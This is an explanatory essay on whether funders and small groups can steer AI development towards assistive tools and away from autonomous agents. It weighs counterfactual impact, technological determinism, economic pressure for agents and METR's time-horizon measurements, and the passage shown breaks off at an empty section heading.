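# Can small actors change the direction of AI? Technological determinism, replaceability and the replies

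## What is being argued, and the terms it needs

A handful of frontier companies train the most capable AI models. Many funders, non-profits, research groups and start-ups also work in the field, with budgets that are a tiny fraction of a frontier company's. Some of these small actors try to change what kind of AI people build, and in particular to favour systems that assist people over systems that replace them. Critics reply that capital and competition have already determined which kind will be built. The dispute is partly an old one about how far human choices shape technology, and partly a practical one about whether a modest grant or a few years of someone's working life can make a difference.

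Suppose ten people are building an AI tool for government officials. An official who must decide whether to close a rural clinic gives the tool the papers on the case. The tool breaks their argument into premises and conclusions, flags unsourced claims and offers the best objection to whatever the official is leaning towards, and the official then decides. Meanwhile, the frontier companies are training agents that could do the official's work by reading the papers, collecting the missing figures, drafting the decision and sending it out.

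The group is imaginary, but it has real counterparts. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, put out a call for AI that improves forecasting and reasoning. Its *Request for Proposals* asked for tools including fact-checkers and argument analysers, with lawmakers and senior officials in mind as users. The funder expected typical grants of $100,000 to $1 million over six months to two years, and a total of about $8–10 million. A $1 million grant would provide $100,000 each for ten people for one year, before computing costs. Coefficient Giving closed the call in February 2026 and said later that month that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and would support fewer projects than it had announced. The Future of Life Foundation's *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* was smaller, with stipends of $25,000 to $50,000 for twelve weeks of pilot work in 2025.

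The frontier companies work on a much larger scale. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) describes an agreement that, until the end of 2028, gives US government bodies free licences (normally $15 per user per month) and half-price usage. More than one million government employees already had access to ChatGPT, and about 23 million people now qualify. OpenAI's researchers also test models on whole pieces of professional work. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) built tasks for 44 occupations from the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. They found that the best models' work at the time was approaching the experts' in quality, and models have improved since.

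But officials sometimes use ChatGPT more like the group's tool than like an agent. OpenAI reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used it to speed up literature reviews that once took days or months, with most first reports ready in under 30 minutes. So a frontier company can threaten the ten-person group either by giving officials a similar assistant or by selling their departments an agent that makes any assistant pointless.

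### Assistive tools, autonomous agents and steering

An assistive tool, which some writers call an augmentation tool, is an AI system that helps a person do a task while the person makes the decisions. An autonomous agent plans and carries out many steps without a person approving each one. People still have a part in what an agent does. In the OECD's *Governing with agentic AI* (2026), a working group drawn from several governments describes a person who sets "the goal and the boundaries rather than directing each step". The group also observes that AI in government is already moving from answering questions and supporting decisions towards acting.

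The difference between an assistive tool and an agent depends more on how people use a system than on the underlying model. The same model can answer an official's questions or run an agent, and an official who signs every recommendation unread is letting the system decide, even if it is called an assistive tool. People can easily confuse this difference with the one between tasks and jobs. In March 2025 Keir Starmer, then the UK's prime minister, told the civil service that nobody should spend substantive time on a task that AI could do better, faster and to the same standard. In the same week the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that the number of civil servants would go down. Monge (2026) points out in *Government is a messy job* that Starmer was talking about tasks and Kyle about jobs. An assistive tool can take over a whole task, such as a first search of the literature, without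 eliminating the job.

Steering means trying to change which AI systems people build, in what order or in what form. Changing the overall speed of AI development is not steering, so neither a campaign to halt all large training runs nor a subsidy for all AI research counts. The ten-person group is steering if its work makes government AI more assistive than it would otherwise be.

Differential AI development is a kind of steering that speeds up risk-reducing AI capabilities relative to risk-increasing ones. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* counts policy analysis and advice among the helpful capabilities, which would cover the group's tool. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security*, separate work on beneficial applications from work on the underlying way of building AI, and the group's work is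 of the first kind. "Assistive" and "risk-reducing" mean different things, though. A chatbot that helps someone make a biological weapon leaves that person in full charge of the decisions, while an agent that watches for dangerous pathogens could lower risk with hardly any human involvement. So people who want to protect human judgement and people who want to reduce catastrophic risk will often, but not always, back the same projects.

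### Counterfactual impact and counterfactual lag

Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens with a contribution and what would have happened without it. *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, gives the example of a bystander who pushes paramedics aside and revives an injured person but, lacking training, permanently damages the patient's spine. The bystander seems to have saved a life, but the patient would have recovered fully in the paramedics' care, so the counterfactual impact is a spinal injury.

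In most cases, someone else would have done much the same thing a bit later. Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would have made the same contribution. Counterfactual lag is how much later an innovation would have arrived without its originators.

Suppose the group releases its tool in January, and that without the group a company would have released an equally good one in July. The counterfactual lag is six months. Suppose also that the tool prevents two bad decisions a month and that officials use it for three years. In a simple count, the group prevents 2 × 36 = 72 bad decisions. But the company's tool would have prevented 2 × 30 = 60 of them, so the group's counterfactual impact is 12, the monthly benefit multiplied by the lag.

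That shortcut works only if the substitute is equally good. If the company's tool would have prevented 1.5 bad decisions a month, it would have prevented 45 in its thirty months, and the group's counterfactual impact rises to 27. More than half of that comes from the group's tool being better, and the rest from its being earlier. An estimate based only on dates can understate a contribution, or overstate it if the substitute would have been better.

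Doing something only slightly sooner than others would have can still matter a lot when the stakes are large. In an essay for 80,000 Hours, Carl Shulman discusses Norman Borlaug, the agronomist whose wheat strains helped to end famines in South Asia. Shulman argues that others would eventually have made Borlaug's discoveries, so his achievement was to bring the technology years sooner. Malaria killed about 781,000 people in 2009, by the World Health Organization's count. Shulman calculates that bringing forward the whole decline of the disease by a year would save that many lives, and that bringing it forward by a day would save 2,139.

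That sum depends heavily on the word "whole". In the malaria case, every later step of the decline also comes earlier. A reader commenting on *Examples of highly counterfactual discoveries*, an online discussion of discoveries that nobody else was close to making, spells out the same assumption for science. If important discoveries come once a year in a fixed sequence, making the 2025 discovery in 2024 brings all the later ones forward by a year too. If each discovery is worth $1 billion a year, the world is then $1 billion a year better off for as long as the pattern lasts. The officials' tool in the example above isn't part of such a sequence, so its advantage ends in July unless the early start leads to something else.

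### Replaced or outcompeted

Sceptics tend to make two different claims to a group like this, often together. One is that somebody else will build the tool anyway. The other is that agents will win and nobody will want the tool. It helps to be exact about the good at stake, which here is that officials reason better and still make the decisions themselves.

"Replaced" means that someone else supplies the same good, so the world still gets it and only the contributor's credit shrinks. "Outcompeted" means that something else crowds the good out, so the world loses it whatever the contributor did. Comparing the world with the group to the world without it gives four possibilities.

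| | Without the group, officials would have the good | Without the group, officials would lack the good |
|---|---|---|
| With the group, officials have the good | Replaced | Full counterfactual impact |
| With the group, officials lack the good | The group got in the way | Outcompeted |

The bottom-left case is not idle. 80,000 Hours warns that a new project may accidentally stop someone else from setting up a better one.

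Both sceptical claims imply that the group's counterfactual impact is zero, which is probably why people conflate them. But they cannot both be true of the same contribution, because officials still get the good if someone else supplies it, but not if competition crowds it out.

A sceptic can still use both claims by applying them to different periods. A company might match the tool within six months, and agents might displace both products in government three years later. The group would then have given officials the tool's benefits six months early, and nobody would have those benefits once agents took over.

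The sceptic can also apply them to different parts of the tool. Coefficient Giving expects AI companies to reduce outright fabrications by default, because customers will not tolerate them. It is less hopeful about subtle errors and biases that do no commercial harm. Customers may even like mild sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with or flattering its user. On that view, somebody else will probably provide the fact-checking that the group's tool offers, but customers may choose more agreeable products over one that tells a minister unwelcome things.

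The good is also different from the product. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt mention earlier generations of translation software that deep learning made obsolete. The makers lost their market, but people can still get a translation, so this is replacement, even if it felt like defeat to the makers.

The two claims need different replies. To answer "replaced", the group has to argue that the substitute would have come much later or been worse. If it loses that argument, it can move to a more neglected problem, and officials are no worse off. To answer "outcompeted", the group has to show that some buyers or rules would keep the tool in use, or that the tool does enough good before it disappears. Arguing about when other suppliers would have arrived doesn't help, because nobody ends up supplying the tool. Losing the argument over "outcompeted" is worse, because moving to another project does nothing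 for the officials.

Some evidence would support one claim and count against the other. If a frontier company launched a near copy of the tool, that would support "replaced" and count against "outcompeted", because it would suggest that the company sees lasting demand for assistive tools. If ministries cancelled their subscriptions and bought agents, the reverse would hold. OpenAI's free licences for governments are harder to interpret. They give officials an assistant, which looks like replacement, but they may also get departments used to a supplier that will later sell them agents.

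### Arrival, order, timing and form

The claim that the direction of AI is "fixed" or "open" is too vague to test, because at least four separate things could be fixed or open.

- Arrival is whether a technology ever comes into existence. Will anyone ever build agents that can do all of an official's work?
- Order is which of two technologies comes first. Will officials have good reasoning tools before their departments have capable agents, or after?
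- Timing is the date at which a technology comes. A delay of two years changes the timing of agents even if their arrival is certain.
- Form is what the technology is like when it comes and the rules under which people use it. An agent that must stop for an official's approval before it cuts off a benefit differs in form from one that need not, and so does an agent that the law forbids to make such decisions at all.

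A person can think that arrival is certain and the other three are entirely undecided. Order and timing are more closely tied, because order is a comparison of dates. Suppose that capable agents are due in July and the reasoning tool in October. Speeding up the tool by four months puts it first. Anyone who accepts that effort can shift a single technology by a few months must also accept that it can change the order, at least between technologies that are due close together. A delay or speed-up that moves every date equally leaves the order unchanged.

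The two sceptical claims also concern different items in this list. The "replaced" claim is usually about timing, that the good will arrive anyway after a short delay. The "outcompeted" claim is more often about form, that AI in government will settle into a form that leaves officials little to decide.

Technological determinism is the view that physical constraints and competition determine which technologies people develop, and in what order, more than anyone's choices do. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) defends the strong version, in which the arrival, order and form of technologies are roughly fixed and only their timing can change somewhat. Other sceptics accept that choices matter but doubt that small actors' choices do. They expect capital, competition and easily obtained training signals to favour autonomous agents, and they expect others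 to supply or outcompete whatever a small actor adds. Supporters of steering often concede much about arrival. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (Forethought, 2025), for example, grants that markets will supply most valuable applications before long, and bases its argument on timing and order. Other supporters care most about form. MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI by and for People* announces grants alongside Humanity AI, a coalition of funders that plans more than $500 million of new investment over five years. The coalition wants AI to enhance people's work rather than replace it, and wants the public to understand that Silicon Valley's vision for AI is "not inevitable".

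## Why competition is said to fix the direction of AI

The strong version of technological determinism is much older than AI. The economist Heilbroner (1967) started *Do Machines Make History?* from Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives a society feudal lords and the steam-mill gives it industrial capitalists. He split the remark into two questions: why technologies appear in the order they do, and how technology then shapes society. The first question bears directly on whether anyone can steer AI.

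He answered that productive technology follows one main path. A society cannot reach the steam-mill before it has used the hand-mill, or nuclear power before it has used electricity. He applied this only to societies that want to develop such technology, and accepted that many have not wanted to.

Heilbroner offered three pieces of evidence. Different people often make the same invention at about the same time, which suggests that inventors work along a common frontier of knowledge. Most advances look gradual, at least in hindsight. Nobody tried to extract power from the atom in 1700, for example. He also believed that many scientists would be willing to predict in general terms what technology could do 25 or even 50 years ahead, which would make little sense if inventions came by chance.

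He thought this evidence reflected two constraints, what people know and what industry can make. Hero of Alexandria invented a steam engine in antiquity, but it remained an expensive toy. An economical engine needed ironworkers who could cast large cylinders accurately, and even James Watt and Matthew Boulton struggled to fit the piston to the cylinder. Such skilled industries need specialised suppliers, and specialisation needs accumulated capital, so a society's stock of capital also limits what it can build at a given time.

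Heilbroner called this case plausible but not proven, and parts of it are weak. Scientists who are willing to make predictions can still be wrong, and he himself cited a catalogue of embarrassing mistakes. The evidence from simultaneous invention also leaves the form of an invention more open than he suggested. He quoted S. C. Gilfillan, a sociologist of invention, who counted 21 basically different means of flying and four ways to make uranium explosive. Heilbroner took such clusters as a sign that inventions come when the time is ripe, but they also suggest that flight can take many forms once its time comes.

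He also conceded that social choice matters a good deal. Interchangeable parts appeared in France and then independently in England, but failed in both for lack of government interest or market demand. They succeeded in America mainly because the government supported them and labour was expensive. His evidence therefore supports a fixed order for technologies that build on one another, but allows for society to influence where and how people use them.

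In Asterisk, Étienne Fortier-Dubois describes his recent attempt to map the whole sequence of inventions, a "tech tree" of more than 1,550 technologies, from stone tools to robotaxis, with over 1,700 links between them. Inventions in it descend from earlier inventions or, occasionally, from something in nature. But a tree like this fixes the order of inventions only along a branch. The hourglass had to come after blown glass, but nothing required it to come before the mechanical clock. As far as anyone can tell, it came a few decades after the clock, and more than a thousand years after people learned to blow glass. A determinist can reasonably reply that water clocks already measured time, so nobody urgently needed the hourglass, but that explanation makes the date depend on demand as well as prerequisites.

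The same limit applies to AI. An argument analyser for officials and an agent that drafts their decisions both depend on language models, but neither has to exist before the other. The fact that inventions depend on earlier ones therefore does not determine which of the two officials get first. Most determinists would say that competition determines the order.

### How competition selects technologies

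Heilbroner thought markets partly explained why technology comes to look like an impersonal force. Under capitalism, he wrote, market considerations largely govern which inventions people make and which they adopt. He thought this could change, but that determinism would remain a problem until the public had far more control over technology than it had in 1967.

The political scientist Allan Dafoe, now at Google DeepMind, developed the argument in a 2015 article, *On Technological Determinism*, and explained it in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. He thinks the word "determinism" covers several claims, some of them hard to deny, though he says scholars mostly use it as a term of criticism for a position that nobody serious would hold.

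The easiest to accept is what he calls technological politics, in which people build their political aims into things. Planners made the boulevards of Paris straight partly so that cavalry could reach a riot quickly. Technological momentum means that a large system tends to keep going once people have invested money and skill in it, as with American cities that spread out around the car. The political theorist Langdon Winner stressed unintended consequences, in which each invention pushes society in a direction nobody planned. Some older writers, including Lewis Mumford and Jacques Ellul, treated technology as a driving force that people merely serve.

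These claims have different implications for a small actor. If people can build politics into a design, a group that gets in early may shape behaviour for decades. If large systems gain momentum, early choices matter a lot and later ones much less. The group can do nothing only if technology is a force of its own, and critics could fairly ask how an abstraction can make people act. Dafoe answers with a theory he calls military–economic adaptationism.

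Competition works rather like natural selection. Groups of people, from firms to whole civilisations, live and work in different ways. When one adopts a technology that makes it richer or stronger in war, it gains resources to grow, trade and fight. The others can copy the technology or gradually lose resources to those that have it. After enough rounds, most of the surviving groups use it, even if hardly anyone wanted that outcome. Opponents of determinism used to say that technology merely opens a door, to which Dafoe replies that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

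Dafoe's main example is Japan. In his account, the Tokugawa rulers gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, and Japan forgot the technology for roughly two centuries. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American steamships and demonstrated his cannon. After about fifteen years of upheaval, Japan set out to learn everything it could about Western industry. The rulers had made a real choice, but it lasted only until a stronger state forced a different one on them. Being an island probably helped it last longer.

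The example also shows why determinism fits large scales better than small ones. Over four centuries, Japan ended up with modern weapons like everyone else. But a historian of almost any decade before 1853 would find rulers making decisions with no foreign fleet nearby. Dafoe observes that scholars who study decisions close up tend to conclude that people shape technology, while those who study long periods tend towards determinism. He compares the first group to scientists who explain waves by wind and thrown stones, and the second to someone who notices that the water is highest when the Moon is overhead. Both explanations can be right, since the wind and the Moon both move the water.

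For AI, then, the theory is most reliable on whether whole economies will use capable agents in the long run. It is little help in predicting which software one ministry will use in 2028. The ten-person group from the earlier example could change the ministry's software without changing the long-run result.

The pressure also varies between organisations. A frontier company that falls behind can lose customers and investors, but a ministry cannot go bankrupt, and no rival ministry will take over its work if its officials insist on making their own decisions. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Dafoe, similarly doubted that fear of invasion shapes housing policy in Britain, which has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours. Dafoe agreed that military competition has declined a lot, but he said that claims about national security are still very influential in domestic politics.

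People also respond to competition that they only expect. Aircraft designers test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of waiting for planes to crash, and a company can likewise switch to agents because its managers have imagined what rivals will do. Including expected competition lets the theory explain more but makes it harder to test, because a decision forced by competition looks much like one produced by a belief in competition. Dafoe acknowledges that a critic could equally attribute such decisions to the ideology of capitalism or of military greatness. If belief accounts for many of these decisions, then campaigns to persuade people that Silicon Valley's vision is not inevitable, like the one the MacArthur Foundation supports, could change what companies build.

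Dafoe has doubts about redirecting technology, because someone must find two workable paths, at least one of which others are not already pursuing, and then foresee which will turn out better. Even one workable next step is commercially valuable, so the market is probably looking for it too. He still considers work on AI safety a very good bet, and advises people to look for problems that the market would not solve in time.

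### The role of capital

Competing at the frontier of AI takes an unusual amount of money. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the capital spending that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft forecast for 2026 and gets $720–740 billion. That is more than 70,000 times what Coefficient Giving expected to spend on its whole call for reasoning tools, although the total covers more than AI.

Investors want a return on this money. Alphabet, Google's parent company, saw its shares fall almost 13% in a day in October 2026 after its earnings and revenue missed expectations, even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled, as Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*. Companies under that pressure will look for the largest market. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Announcing Mechanize Inc*, point to wages, which they put at around $18 trillion a year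 in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide. Those figures are total wages, not a forecast of sales, but they help explain why investors might prefer a product that does the worker's job to one that helps the worker do it.

Capital can also fix a direction through momentum, because sunk costs can make it harder to choose another path later. Dafoe recommends considering this before any large investment in new infrastructure. But he suspects that people exaggerate such effects, and that the technology with the better balance of costs and benefits would often have won anyway.

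Companies' spending on AI makes it likely that more capable models will arrive fairly soon. It does much less to determine what form those models take, because a data centre can run an official's assistant just as well as an agent.

### The case that the future is already written

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett and colleagues combine most of these ideas into one argument, outlined below. Brackets show the kind of claim each premise supports.

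1. Every technology depends on earlier ones, in a tree that nobody designed. (Order)
2. Once the prerequisites exist, somebody soon makes the invention, and often several people do so independently. (Arrival and timing)
3. Societies that have no contact develop similar technologies when they face similar problems, because there is often only one efficient solution. (Arrival and form)
4. When a technology offers quick, overwhelming advantages that nothing else can provide, attempts to prevent it fail. (Arrival)
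5. Agents that can do whole jobs will offer such advantages, and assistive tools will not. (Arrival and form)

The conclusion of this argument is that agents that fully replace human labour will come whatever anyone now chooses, and that people can only decide whether to hasten them or wait for others to build them.

The first premise is close to Heilbroner's view and, like it, fixes order only along a branch. Barnett and colleagues give some striking examples to support the second. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found that they could make aluminium by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through it. Hans von Ohain in Germany reportedly ran his first jet engine in March 1937, and Frank Whittle in Britain ran his in April. On 14 February 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for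 almost identical telephones, with Bell's the fifth filing of the day and Gray's the thirty-ninth. Without Bell, people would probably have had the telephone at about the same time. But these cases are hand-picked, and the hourglass would have been a weaker example.

Barnett and colleagues' AI example is GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022. From the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue, they infer that enough computing power for a model of that level became available only around 2020. Dafoe gives a reason to expect such short gaps in AI between when something becomes possible and when someone does it. An idea that needs a lot of computing cannot work while computing is expensive, but once computing is very cheap, any doctoral student can try the idea, so somebody is likely to find it.

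The GPT-4 inference is weaker than it looks. Nvidia's revenue partly reflects how many people wanted to train neural networks, so human choices helped determine when the chips became available. Whether two years counts as "soon" also depends on the scale. It is very little in the history of writing, but it is as long as the longest grant that Coefficient Giving described as typical.

Barnett and colleagues support the third premise with the example of the Aztecs, whose civilisation had evolved separately from Europe's for over 10,000 years. When Hernán Cortés arrived in 1519, the Aztecs had irrigated farming, street grids, currency, tax officials and a monarch. This is good evidence that a technology will arrive, but weaker evidence about the form it will take. Another of their examples suggests that form can vary, since people invented writing in several places but put it on clay in Mesopotamia,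 papyrus in Egypt and bamboo in China. The difference between an AI assistant that advises an official and an agent that replaces one is also a difference of form, though it may matter more than the difference between clay and papyrus.

Barnett and colleagues accompany the fourth premise with a test of whether humanity controls technology at all. They argue that limits on nuclear power prove little, because coal, gas and water can produce electricity too. They consider nuclear weapons a better test, because no conventional weapon comes close to matching them, and several countries built them despite international efforts to stop their spread. Looking for cases without substitutes is sensible, but people have to decide what counts as a substitute before they know how a case turned out. Otherwise a determinist can explain away any successful restraint, either by finding a substitute or by arguing,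 as Barnett and colleagues do with human cloning, that the advantages would have taken too long to appear.

Even if all five premises hold, they leave open the timing of a technology and part of its form, which is more than the title suggests. Barnett and colleagues accept that barriers can delay a technology and that regulating its use may be possible. They deny only that humanity can do without it. Their concession about delay is also hard to reconcile with their claim that technologies will come in roughly the same order whatever people do, because a barrier that delays only agents could let reasoning tools arrive first.

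The three men ran Mechanize, a company with an interest in the conclusion. It builds simulated workplaces in which AI labs train models on tasks such as debugging software, and its long-term goal is to enable the automation of all valuable work. This interest is a reason to check the argument carefully, but it does not make the argument wrong. Their essay ends by inviting software engineers to join them and "help accelerate the inevitable". The invitation is consistent with the argument, because someone who thinks only the timing can be changed can still want the result sooner.

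But Mechanize was itself a small actor, and by its founders' reasoning someone else would soon have built similar training environments. Google still sought the company's technology and talent in a proposed $1.5 billion deal, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026). A buyer who expected to get the same thing cheaply within a few months would have little reason to consider paying that much.

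The fifth premise matters most to the choice between assisting people and replacing them, and the test of substitutes applies to it too. If good assistive tools gave a ministry nearly everything that agents could, agents would be like nuclear power, and society could restrain them without giving up much. Barnett and colleagues reply that tools are a poor substitute because every tool still needs a person to use it.

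## Why autonomous agents are expected to displace assistive tools

The independent researcher Gwern gave the best-known version of this reply in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. The essay answers a 2011 proposal by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky's model for safe AI was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the driver the best one. In his account, such software first works out which action would do best on some measure, then either explains the result to the user, as a tool, or carries out the action, as an agent. Programmers can nearly always separate the two steps, so he expected that even very advanced AI could remain a tool.

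Gwern argues that assistive tools are at an economic disadvantage because the person in the process slows it down and eventually adds mistakes. Gwern also thinks that an AI that can act becomes better at thinking, so agents would outperform tools even at giving advice.

### The cost of waiting for a person

The economic objection rests on Amdahl's law, which gives the gain from speeding up one part of a process. If that part takes a share p of the time and becomes s times faster, the whole process becomes

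1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. However large s gets, the result stays below 1 / (1 − p).

Suppose a department takes ten hours to handle each appeal against a refused benefit, five to prepare the file and five for an official to review it. Software that prepares the file ten times faster cuts the total to 5.5 hours, a speed-up of about 1.8. Even if preparation were instant, the review would still take five hours, so the software can at most double the speed. Gwern makes the same calculation for high-frequency trading and calls this limit a crippling disadvantage.

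If the review takes only one of the ten hours, the maximum possible speed-up rises to 10, and preparing the work ten times faster brings the total down to 0.9 + 1 = 1.9 hours, a speed-up of 5.3. But the faster the tool, the greater the department's proportional gain from removing the reviewer. Before the software arrived, dropping the review would have cut ten hours to nine. Now it would cut 1.9 hours to 0.9, making the process more than twice as fast.

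Elapsed time matters far more to a trader than to a ministry, though. A department with a backlog can hire a second reviewer and settle twice as many appeals, even if each takes as long as before. A decision to close a rural clinic may need months of consultation, so saving an hour of reading hardly matters. Wages are harder for a ministry to avoid, because the same formula applies to money, and once preparation costs almost nothing, the official's salary is most of the cost of an appeal.

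The department could compromise by having the official review one appeal in ten. This would add an average of six minutes per appeal instead of an hour, reducing the total to one hour. But the software would then decide the other nine appeals alone, so it would be an autonomous agent subject to audits.

Advanced chess, in which people play with the help of chess programs, shows how much of a task can shift from people to programs. In Gwern's account, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch tactical blunders. Through the late 1990s and early 2000s, people who were not grandmasters let the programs do most of the playing and contributed by choosing well among the suggested moves. Around 2007 this approach began to fail, as human mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced click, increasingly decided games. People now mainly prepare openings for the programs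 to use.

Chess players could see this happening because every game has a clear result, and all they wanted from the partnership was to win. Officials seldom find out whether a decision was right, so a ministry could keep its reviewers long after they had stopped helping, or dismiss them while they were still useful. Gwern adds that people get worse at checking a machine's work as they come to rely on it, much like drivers who follow satellite navigation.

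The most practical economic reply is that mistakes cost money too. Suppose the software gets one appeal in 100 wrong, each mistake costs the department £20,000 in compensation and legal fees, and the official catches half of them. The review then saves 0.01 × 0.5 × £20,000 = £100 per appeal, which is more than the £40 cost of an hour's work. If the software improves to one mistake in 500, the review saves only £20, which is less than it costs. Courts and legislators can keep the official in place by making mistakes more expensive, but they will have to keep raising that cost as the software improves.

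Gwern concedes that regulation and the fear of rare disasters "may slow or stop the adoption" of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to continue. The evidence is mixed. Trading firms accepted the danger and took people out of the loop, which left little chance for anyone to step in when something went wrong, as happened at Knight Capital. Airliners still carry pilots, although Gwern doubts that human pilots make flying safer on balance. Where the public fears a disaster and a regulator can require human control, people may stay in charge for decades after the economic case for them has weakened.

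### How acting could improve thinking

Gwern's other objection, which would apply even if nobody minded waiting for a person, is that learning is often much faster when the learner chooses what to look at. Suppose a program has to find the income at which people stop qualifying for a benefit, and can learn only whether a given income qualifies. If somebody feeds it incomes at random, it needs roughly 1,000 of them to locate the threshold to within a thousandth of the range. If it chooses the incomes itself, it can test the midpoint of the remaining range each time. Each test halves the range, so ten are enough, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

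Gwern sees similar gains throughout an AI system. A neural network can choose which parts of a text to focus on and how much computation to spend on a hard problem. Training software can choose the examples, the pace of learning and the design of the network. This fits the "bitter lesson" that general methods with more computing power tend to beat hand-built ones. A system can also act on its surroundings and learn from the result. The Go program AlphaGo learned to predict moves in human games, which brought it to professional level. It then became superhuman by playing against itself, which took it into positions absent from the human games in its data.

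Gwern also gives a short proof that agents can at least match tools. An agent that only communicates is a tool, so an agent that has learned when not to act can match the best tool where action is useless and outperform it where action helps. This assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting and plans far enough ahead to benefit from its experiments.

The proof compares only abilities, but buyers care about more than that. An official may reasonably prefer software that cannot cut off a benefit to software that can but usually doesn't. Most of the choices on Gwern's list, such as which papers to read first and how long to spend on each, also leave the official to decide whether to close the clinic.

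Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity*, treat Google's Deep Research as a typical agent because it searches the web, evaluates what it finds and assembles a report without a person overseeing each step. But an economist who reads the report and then writes a paper is using it as an assistive tool, so Gwern may well be right that the best tools will work as agents internally.

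The computer scientist Boaz Barak disputes the claim about intelligence. He accepts that people will build useful agents, and he does not think a human must always be in the loop. But he expects specialisation, because training a model to predict a fixed body of data is a very efficient way to turn computing power into intelligence. He describes a chatbot like GPT-3.5 as an "intelligence forklift", a next-word predictor that took 99.9% of the computing, plus a light adapter that makes it useful. The predictor supplies most of the intelligence and is not an agent.

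Barak's 99.9% figure describes an early chatbot. Barber and Denain, who surveyed the industry for the research group Epoch AI, report that AI companies have since put more and more computing into reinforcement learning, beginning with OpenAI's o1. The forklift comparison is now a less accurate description of how companies train models, but it is still a good reason to think that assistants and agents can share much of their development cost.

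### The effect of cheap training signals

The growth of reinforcement learning gives sceptics another argument, based on what companies can train rather than what customers want. A model tries a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training software adjusts the model to use the successful approaches more often. The model learns nothing if every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, because there is nothing to compare. Several people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted tasks that a model solves at least once in 64 or 128 attempts.

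Training therefore requires a huge number of grades, and each has to be quick, cheap and hard to fake. Mathematics and coding came first because they offer verifiable rewards, training signals that a computer can check automatically. For example, it can compare an answer with the known solution or run tests on a repaired program. Companies are now building similar tasks from office work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records.

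Grading whether a person reasoned better is much harder. Suppose officials decide well 60% of the time on their own and 65% of the time with the ten-person group's tool. A standard trial would need nearly 1,500 decisions with the tool and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Somebody would also have to judge every decision, perhaps years later. The group would then have one comparison for one version of the tool, while a coding model can get 64 grades on a single task in an afternoon. A company with a fixed training budget will therefore tend to improve its models more at finishing tasks alone than at helping people think.

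There is now a market for these training tasks and for environments, the simulated workplaces that Mechanize and its competitors build. Barber and Denain report that a task typically costs $200–2,000 and a copy of a website about $20,000, and that contracts are often worth six or seven figures a quarter. A $1 million grant would therefore buy 500 to 5,000 tasks. Mechanize estimates that training would take about another $2,400 of computing per task.

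Estimates of the whole market vary widely. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 press report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. In *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, the venture capital firm Wing estimates Anthropic's actual spending at tens of millions of dollars a year and expects AI companies' spending to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, the host says one supplier's annualised revenue grew from $1 billion to $2 billion in about four months, though such suppliers often sell other training data too.

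Companies can train models on some kinds of assistance. They can score forecasts against what happens, use software to check whether a cited document exists, and have a language model grade an attempt against written criteria. Barber and Denain also found growing interest in environments where a model works with a user over several turns. Training on users' ratings of the help they get is risky because, as Gwern notes, human raters are easily fooled by text that is fluent but wrong. A tool trained on officials' approval might learn to please them rather than help them.

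The record so far fits the sceptics' argument. The non-profit METR rates tasks by how long they take a human expert. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) estimated the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In March 2026, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* reported horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months after Opus 4.5.

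*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's latest results in November 2026. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the task length they could handle was doubling about every 3.6 months.

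The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the individual estimates. Cotra's estimate of twelve hours had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the assumptions about human completion times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%, while a plausible systematic error could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Equal multiples also do not mean equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

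Most of these tasks also suit automatic training. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the original tasks as well-specified software work that a computer can score, and warns that most jobs are messier. The November update added some tasks that need more judgement, and the models did worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found that none of the AI evaluations designed by models were useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

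This gap gives departments a reason to leave difficult judgements to officials for now. But the ten-person group's argument analyser runs on the same kind of model, and a model that is worse than people at marking philosophical arguments may also miss the flaw in a case for closing a clinic.

### What an economy without agents would give up

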